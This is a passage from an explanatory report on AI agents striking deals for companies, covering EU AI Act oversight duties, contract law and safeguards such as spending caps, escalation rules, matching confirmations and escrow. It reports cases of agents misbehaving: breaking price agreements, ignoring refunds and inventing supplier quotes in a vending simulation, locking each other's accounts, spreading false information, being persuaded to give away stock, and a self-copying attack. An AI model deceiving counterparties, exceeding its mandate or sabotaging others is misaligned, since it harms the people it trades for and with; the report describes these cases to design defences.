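The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. Depending on the version, the buyer gets out of the deal automatically, only if both companies agree after a review, or only if it gives prompt notice. The last version lets the buyer choose whether to keep the deal, which could tempt it to reject the 400 servers if prices fall the next morning and keep them if prices rise. Requiring prompt notice reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it.

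### What the EU requires of human oversight

Contract law accepts deals that nobody reviewed, but another body of law can still require supervision. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

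- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, at least two people must confirm the result separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

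The duty to make overseers aware of over-reliance addresses a real problem, but awareness may not change much. In Anthropic's test, paid reviewers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A stop button halts the buyer's agent but doesn't cancel an order Harlow has already accepted.

Most purchasing agents won't fall under Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is part of, certain regulated products and needs an outside safety assessment. *High-risk AI systems*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys and medical devices as examples of these products. A system can also be high-risk because of its use in one of eight sensitive areas. datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services,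 law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Buying servers isn't one of these areas, but an agent that bargains with job applicants over their pay might be high-risk because it is used in employment.

The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

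The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents aren't a separate category under the Act and that the existing definitions cover them, but calls these views preliminary. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to deal with people. On 19 May, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, point out that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators.

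High-risk agents may struggle to comply even with the extra time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It advises providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider would never be able to complete that list for an agent that finds new counterparties by itself.

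### Whether existing law is enough

Lawyers who think existing law is adequate start from the principle that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. Proskauer describes the legal basis of electronic transactions as well established, even though AI agents are new. UNCITRAL likewise assumed that courts could apply existing rules to unexpected outputs, and made Article 8 optional partly because a special rule might interfere with national contract law. Separate rules for agents would also be odd, because the same order could have different legal effects depending on whether a clerk or an agent sent it.

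Others doubt that the tool comparison still fits. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* accepts the comparison for fixed-rule programs, whose users intend to contract even if they don't know the terms in real time. But it questions whether the law stretches intention too far when an agent sets the terms by its own judgement. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. On that view, a manager who told an agent to "get whatever the database team needs" may not have agreed to buy forty servers. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when, according to Clubic, it said that no legal or political framework yet existed for AI that buys and sells on people's behalf.

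Anthropic's statement is too strong on the simplest question, whether two agents can form a contract, because UETA and E-SIGN already allow it. Scholz's argument is more convincing, but it would put the risk of a vague instruction on Harlow, which never saw the instruction, rather than on the manager who wrote it. Courts will probably prefer to hold the manager's company to the deal. They have much less guidance for cases where one model makes a mistake and another exploits it.

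Contract law also offers little help when no single deal is flawed, as when suppliers' agents raise their prices in step without any agreement. Each sale is a valid contract at a price the buyer accepted. The buyer would have to turn to competition law, which in many countries requires proof that the suppliers coordinated, and the suppliers' logs may contain no such proof.

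## Safeguards that do not need a person to approve every step

Automatic checks can stop many bad deals before they bind anyone, whereas a court can decide who pays only long after the damage. The checks also leave people free to review the few deals that need judgement. A company can install some of these checks on its own, but others work only if its counterparties accept them too.

### Limits outside the model

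An agent processes a limit in its instructions as text, like the rest of its input, so a persuasive counterparty may talk it into an exception. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal staff persuaded an AI agent to give away its entire stock, including a games console and a live fish. Checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have blocked the giveaway, however persuasive the staff were.

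A company can also limit which tools it gives an agent. If a purchasing agent has a tool for requesting quotes but none for changing a supplier's bank details, it can't redirect a payment, whatever messages it receives. For the actions the agent does need, the company can add a policy engine, a program that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before it goes ahead. In *Your agents are leaving the building*, Grannis (2026) quotes Ben McCormack, a colleague at Google Cloud, who recommends both.

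A spending limit on each order needs to be paired with a limit on how often the agent can order. If a fault made the agent place a $200,000 order every minute, it would commit $12 million in an hour without exceeding its limit on any single order. A cap of two orders an hour would hold the total to $400,000. Reid and colleagues recommend such caps on the rate of actions and on total spending, but note that the right threshold is hard to find. A cap that suits a quiet month may block legitimate orders in a busy one.

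Software can also keep confidential information from the agent. In one design that Reid and colleagues describe, the agent works only with placeholders such as "customer number", and a separate program inserts the real value after checking that the recipient may have it. A reservation price is harder to hide, because the agent needs some idea of what to accept. The buyer could give its agent a target of $4,700 and keep the $5,000 ceiling in the payment software. The agent could not reveal the ceiling, but it might reject an offer of $4,900 that the company would have accepted.

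The evidence is better for limits enforced by code than for most other safeguards. A sandbox completely stopped the self-copying attack on OpenClaw agents, and a fixed rule for choosing the winning bid protected Salesforce's simulated auctions from deceptive agents. But people have to write and update the rules, and the agent will miss any good deal that a rule forbids.

### A last look at the agent's authority

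A fresh check of authority compares the final terms with the permissions on record just before the agent accepts. It stops deals based on an outdated limit, such as the $20,000 limit that should have been $10,000. Reid and colleagues propose repeating the check after every delay, retry or handover to another agent. They base their case for it on how such failures arise and do not report a trial.

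The check needs only one database query, but it cannot run when the database is down. Blocking every acceptance during an outage would lose the company deals, while allowing them all would remove the protection. One compromise is to let only small orders proceed until the database is back.

### Separate memory for each counterparty

An agent that negotiates with three suppliers in one long conversation may tell one what another has offered. Telling the agent to keep offers private is not enough to prevent this. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models were explicitly told to protect privacy but still leaked private details in roughly 40% of their summaries of meetings with several parties. Those tests date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better. Running a separate session for each supplier is more reliable, because the agent talking to Harlow has never seen a rival's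 quote.

Separation makes coordination harder, as it did for group meetings in Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments. A buyer's agent that can't compare quotes has the same problem.

The buyer could get most of both benefits by having each session write its supplier's price and delivery date into a table that the other sessions can't read. A program, or an agent that never talks to suppliers, would then pick the best offer. But the negotiating agent could no longer tell a supplier that a competitor is cheaper, which is sometimes the buyer's best argument.

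### A sample escalation rule

Some deals need judgement that fixed limits can't provide, but a company can't have people read everything its agents write. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output.

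Reid and colleagues would let software handle actions that are low in risk and easy to reverse, and send people the ones that are costly, irreversible or unfamiliar. For a purchasing agent with a mandate to buy hardware for up to $200,000 per order, the rule might look like this:

1. Block the deal if it exceeds the mandate.
2. Ask a person if orders from this supplier over the past seven days, including this one, add up to more than $100,000.
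3. Ask a person if the company would lose more than $5,000 by cancelling the next day.
4. Ask a person if the supplier is new, its bank account has changed, the price differs by more than 20% from what the company usually pays, or the deal contains a term that is not on the company's standard list.
5. Otherwise accept, and pick one deal in 50 at random for someone to read later.
6. If nobody answers before the offer expires, decline it.

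Ordinary code applies the rule, because an agent that wants to finish its task might describe an unusual deal as routine. Here is the result for three deals made some weeks apart:

| Deal | Value | Loss if cancelled next day | Anything new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers from Harlow at $4,800, with a 5% fee for cancelling | $19,200 | $960 | No | The agent accepts |
| Forty servers from Harlow at $4,750, with free cancellation for 24 hours | $190,000 | $0 | No | A person decides, because of the value |
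| Memory modules from an unknown supplier, paid in advance, with no refunds | $8,000 | $8,000 | Yes | A person decides, because of the possible loss and the new supplier |

A rule based on value alone would have let the memory order through, although the company could lose more on it overnight than on the forty servers. The seven-day total in step 2 prevents an agent from splitting the server order into two orders of $95,000, perhaps at the supplier's suggestion. Step 6 will make the company miss some good deals with short deadlines. The company could have the agent ask for an extension first. If a supplier refuses to wait an hour for a $190,000 order, that is useful information for the buyer.

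The thresholds should depend on how much the reviewers can read. The company with 200 purchasing agents could review about 2% of its deals, so it would apply the rule to last month's deals and adjust the thresholds until the rule flagged about 2% of them. If the queue still grows too long, Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They also suggest planting known bad deals in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

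The evidence for escalation is mixed. Turan's simulated reviewer caught more dangerous actions when software sent it fewer cases, but the people in Yan's experiment approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that their own rules referred to them. Neither study involved purchases between companies. Grannis's colleagues suggest that an agent first only advise, then prepare deals for a person to sign, and finally act alone within limits. A company could move an agent up a stage for one supplier at a time.

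### Shared definitions and matching confirmations

Nothing in the buyer's own software would have prevented the quarrel over "delivery by 1 March", because both companies' agents followed their instructions. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree in advance on the meaning of important terms, including "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". A standard message format alone doesn't settle what these terms mean. People have to spend time writing the definitions, which cover only the terms that somebody expected to cause trouble.

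Once the companies have definitions, their agents can confirm the terms before the deal becomes binding. Each agent independently fills in a copy of the same form, and software compares the two copies.

| Field | Buyer's form | Harlow's form | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Price per server | $4,750 | $4,750 | Yes |
| Delivery date | 1 March | 1 March | Yes |
| Delivery means | Arrival at the data centre | Handover to the carrier | No |

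Here the software would send the agents back to negotiate. Without the last row, the forms would match and the companies would discover the problem in March. The contract also has to make the deal binding only when the forms match. Otherwise one side could point to an earlier "that works for us" and claim that the agents had already agreed.

Matching confirmations add one more exchange of messages, during which a fast-moving price can change. In the Salesforce study, one buyer's agent asked for a line-by-line comparison unprompted, so current models can do this, but one case doesn't show that they will do it reliably. The comparison also can't show whether the deal is a good one, and many of the matching contracts in that study gave up money the agents could have secured.

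Chugh and colleagues propose building the order of such steps into a "social harness" with five layers. The lowest layer handles identity, and the next ensures that messages arrive reliably and in order. Of the two layers above these, one blocks inappropriate actions and the other enforces the rules of the task, such as allowing only an acceptance or a counter-proposal to follow a proposal. The top layer deals with violations.

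### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period gives a principal time to withdraw after the agents have agreed. It can catch an order for 400 servers instead of 40 before the mistake becomes expensive. Reid and colleagues propose it as a rule of the marketplace, so that sellers know to wait before shipping or turning away other buyers. Somebody, or a second automatic check, still has to review the deal during that time, so a ten-minute period at three in the morning won't help if the review depends on a person who is asleep.

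The seller bears most of the cost. Suppose the buyer may cancel free for 24 hours and another supplier offers the same servers for $4,600 each. The buyer can switch and save $6,000, while Harlow has held its stock for a day and earned nothing. An agent could also place orders with five suppliers at once and cancel four. A marketplace could charge a cancellation fee of 1%, which would be $1,900 here. It could instead allow cancellation only for errors, but someone would then have to decide what counts as an error.

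Delays can also make a market more stable. If thousands of customers' agents must wait a day before switching insurers, an insurer has time to respond before they all arrive. But a delay can't help once an agent has given away a secret, and it is impractical in advertising auctions that clear in milliseconds. Cooling-off periods for agents are still only a proposal.

### Escrow and the value of a promise

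In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it once the seller delivers. This protects the buyer from paying for servers that never arrive, and the seller from shipping to a company that won't pay.

A simulation by the testing firm Andon Labs suggests that some agents break their promises when nothing enforces them. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, three models each ran a vending machine on the same virtual street for a simulated year, with instructions to maximise profit. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price of $2.15 per drink and then charged $2.14. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements on prices, ignored valid refund requests and invented cheaper quotes to get discounts from suppliers. It also finished with the highest balance ever recorded in the test. The other models wrote to the simulated management to demand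 penalties, but the management never intervened.

No court should enforce an agreement to keep prices up, and customers in a real market would have benefited from the broken price agreements. The refunds are a better argument for escrow, because a third party holding a deposit from each machine's operator could have paid customers without asking the agent.

Escrow ties up money and usually involves a fee. At an annual interest rate of 6%, holding $190,000 for the three weeks until delivery costs about $656. Escrow's weak point is the condition for releasing the money. In Salesforce's simulated $428 dispute, the marketplace's agent held the money but accepted the wrong side's account, so payment for the servers should depend on the carrier's record of delivery. Reid and colleagues also mention smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can enforce a promise automatically. These can release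 money when a digital record appears, but they can't verify what is in the boxes.

### Disputes, joint tests and automatic suspension

Companies can agree in advance how they will handle a failure. Reid and colleagues propose that the contract name an arbitrator, specify what evidence counts and set the authoritative meaning of disputed terms. Without this, each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly, leaving the dispute unresolved. Such a procedure doesn't prevent failures and works only at human speed, but it takes little effort to write.

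In joint testing, the buyer and Harlow would look for failures before they cost money. They would connect their agents in a test environment and run them through awkward cases, such as a lost confirmation, a spending limit that falls during the negotiation, or a planted instruction in a delivery schedule. They would repeat these tests whenever either company changed its model or instructions. For a buyer with many suppliers, this is practical only if software runs the tests.

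Disclosure is the harder problem. Harlow may not want its customer to watch its sales agent bargain a thousand times, because the buyer could learn how quickly the agent concedes. A neutral operator could run the tests and report only the faults. Reid and colleagues add that an agent may behave differently in a test than in a real deal, so a clean result doesn't rule out misconduct. Joint tests have found real faults in laboratory studies such as Salesforce's, but tests between companies that trade with each other are mostly still a recommendation.

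With automatic suspension, a marketplace monitors agents while they trade and slows or stops them when activity crosses a threshold. It watches for patterns such as sellers raising prices in step or thousands of buyers switching at once. Stock exchanges have similar circuit breakers. Reid and colleagues would start with mild measures, such as a limit on the number of orders, before pausing the whole market. They would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

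Suspending agents over a false alarm stops honest trade. For example, three server makers might raise prices at the same time because memory chips have become more expensive, and suspending their agents would leave buyers with nowhere to order. The marketplace also needs a plan for orders in progress, and a suspended agent has to stop any helper agents it started.

Claude Code already has a simple version of this for a single agent. It goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row. Excluding an agent by hand can take much longer. The operators of AI Village, the public experiment in which four agents searched for an invented contact list, banned OpenAI's o3 only after it had spread false information for months, and the ban applied only on their own platform.

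### What works without a shared platform

A company keeps all its internal safeguards when it deals with strangers. The others depend on how much the two sides share.

| Safeguard | When it acts | With an unknown counterparty | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and limits outside the model | Before each action | Works | Tested, and in use |
| Fresh authority check | Just before acceptance | Works | Proposed |
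| Separate memory | Throughout | Works | Tested in simulated scheduling |
| Escalation | Before acceptance | Works, with stricter thresholds | Tested, but not in trade between companies |
| Shared definitions | Before the negotiation | Works if both use the same published terms | Proposed |
| Matching confirmations | Before the deal binds | Works if the other agent supports them | Seen in an experiment, proposed as a rule |
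| Cooling-off period | After acceptance | Only if the seller honours it | Proposed |
| Escrow | Until delivery | Works if both trust the holder | Simulated |
| Dispute procedure | After a failure | Weak, since the other side may be impossible to find | Simulated |
| Joint testing | Before launch and after changes | Only against stand-ins the company builds | Tested in laboratories |
| Automatic suspension | During abnormal activity | Only for the company's own agents | In use for single agents, proposed for markets |

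A marketplace makes most of the shared safeguards much easier because it can impose one set of terms on everybody. Two companies with a standing contract can manage nearly all of these safeguards without a marketplace. The exception is suspension across a whole market, which needs someone who sees all the trading and has the power to stop it. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody has that power in open environments, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other people's business.

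Companies can decide beforehand which unknown parties their agents may deal with, how large the deals may be, and when the agents should withdraw. For example, a buyer might let its agent spend up to $500 with an unknown supplier, provided that it pays only on delivery.

### Anthropic's work on negotiating norms

These safeguards all work outside the model, but a developer can also try to change how the model itself negotiates. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about this. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the report cites people familiar with the company's thinking, who describe a search for "negotiating norms" for agents whose users want different things. Anthropic declined to comment and has published no such norms.

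One open question is when an agent should check with its user. Asking is worthwhile if the expected cost of the mistake it could prevent is higher than the cost of the interruption. If there is a 10% chance that the buyer's staff would reject refurbished servers, and the mistake would cost $5,000, the question is worth about $500, far more than five minutes of a manager's time. The same question about a $3 cable would not be worth the interruption. But the agent has to estimate its own uncertainty, and Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate how confident they are. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, the agents' lack of knowledge about their users did more harm than poor trading. This suggests that agents should ask more questions before the negotiation starts, when no counterparty is waiting.

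Anthropic is also considering how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", a word Realtid quotes from the report. Experiments have found agents that were too wary and agents that were too trusting. Agents were too trusting in a test based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden liar. The deceiving agents won 70% of games, although Reid and colleagues describe the game as roughly balanced for competent human players. Chugh and colleagues' agents were also too trusting when they changed existing appointments because of unverified claims that these had been cancelled.

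Too much suspicion can be just as destructive. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *일 시켰더니 AI끼리 싸우네···각각 일하다 서로 충돌하고 반성문까지 썼다* describes one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, in which three Claude agents each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. Nobody had told them about each other. When their work kept disappearing, they concluded that someone was sabotaging them and began to shut down each other's programs and lock each other's accounts. Some later realised that the others were agents with different instructions, left messages explaining their goals and agreed on a truce. Older models were less likely to stop fighting. Anthropic suggested, among other things, penalties for breaking rules and a way for agents to refer conflicts between their goals to a human manager.

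A sensible norm would probably let agents doubt a claim without being hostile to whoever made it. The buyer's agent can check every delivery notice from Harlow against the carrier's record and still negotiate politely.

The third idea is a signed statement of the user's instructions, and accounts of it differ. ITHome's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则* describes a document in which the user confirms the task and the rules to the agent. NDTV Profit describes digitally signed documents that verify the user's instructions and goals. A document meant for the agent would help it recognise instructions that come from someone else. If Harlow could also verify the document, it would work as a mandate and protect the buyer when the agent exceeded its terms, but the buyer would have to leave out its $5,000 ceiling to keep Harlow from seeing it.

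Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* observes that until there is a law, the companies that design the agents write the rules. Anthropic's norms would bind only its own models, so a Claude agent that cared about a fair outcome might concede more to a competitor's agent that did not, leaving its own user with a worse deal. Law firms are a natural model, because lawyers owe loyalty to one client while following rules of conduct that also bind the other side's lawyer. Agents do not yet have such shared rules.

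### Fixed code or shared standards

Designers disagree about how much an agent should decide. Some would keep every binding decision in fixed code and use language models only to search and discuss, as with Cognizant's Arbiter, which calculates the price from two sealed limits. Reid and colleagues describe a similar option for open environments, in which a company limits its agents to narrow goals and few actions and accepts that they will be less useful.

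The advantage of a formula is that no argument or planted instruction can change it, but it is also less flexible. A program that handles only price will never offer faster delivery. Whenever a deal doesn't fit, someone has to write new code or take over, which brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. If a third party runs the code, both companies depend on it and have to trust it with their limits.

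Others expect general agents to negotiate whatever their principals need, under standards that many organisations share. Ashwin Ram, another of Grannis's colleagues at Google Cloud, foresees agents that can work with a new partner's agents without a custom connection, once they can verify each other's identity and agree on how to handle data. Mynavi News reports that the Mitsubishi Research Institute proposes working towards this one industry at a time. Each industry would have a platform to check qualifications, evaluate agents' abilities and handle local trading customs and legal requirements, so that companies would not each have to pay to establish trust. The institute argues that Japan should gain experience while keeping the risks under control, rather than wait until they are gone.

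Much of what this approach needs doesn't exist yet. Reid and colleagues compare the gap to the early encrypted web, where the free service Let's Encrypt eventually issued the certificates that most websites needed. They see no organisation with the standing and the money to do the same for agents. Vendors may also adopt incompatible standards, so a supplier like Harlow would have to support several.

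The more profitable approach depends on how often flexibility helps and how often it goes wrong. Suppose an agent that can discuss any term earns the buyer an extra $4,000 on one order in 20, or $200 per order on average. Losing one $190,000 order in every 950 would cancel that gain. Nobody knows either rate for real trade between companies, and both surely differ between standard servers and a custom-built machine.

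A single deal can also use both approaches. The buyer's agent could discuss delivery, warranty and configuration freely with Harlow's, while fixed code compares the confirmations, checks the mandate and sends the acceptance. On present evidence, this is the better choice for an order of $190,000, because the tests support using code for anything a company can express as a number or a list, and agents for finding terms that nobody listed.

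The companies would still depend on a platform if they traded through one. Its owner could raise fees, favour its own agents or exclude a supplier, and a supplier that left would lose the ratings and transaction history built up there. Harlow and the buyer can reduce that risk by signing their confirmations with their own keys and keeping copies, so that the record of their dealings doesn't belong to the platform.
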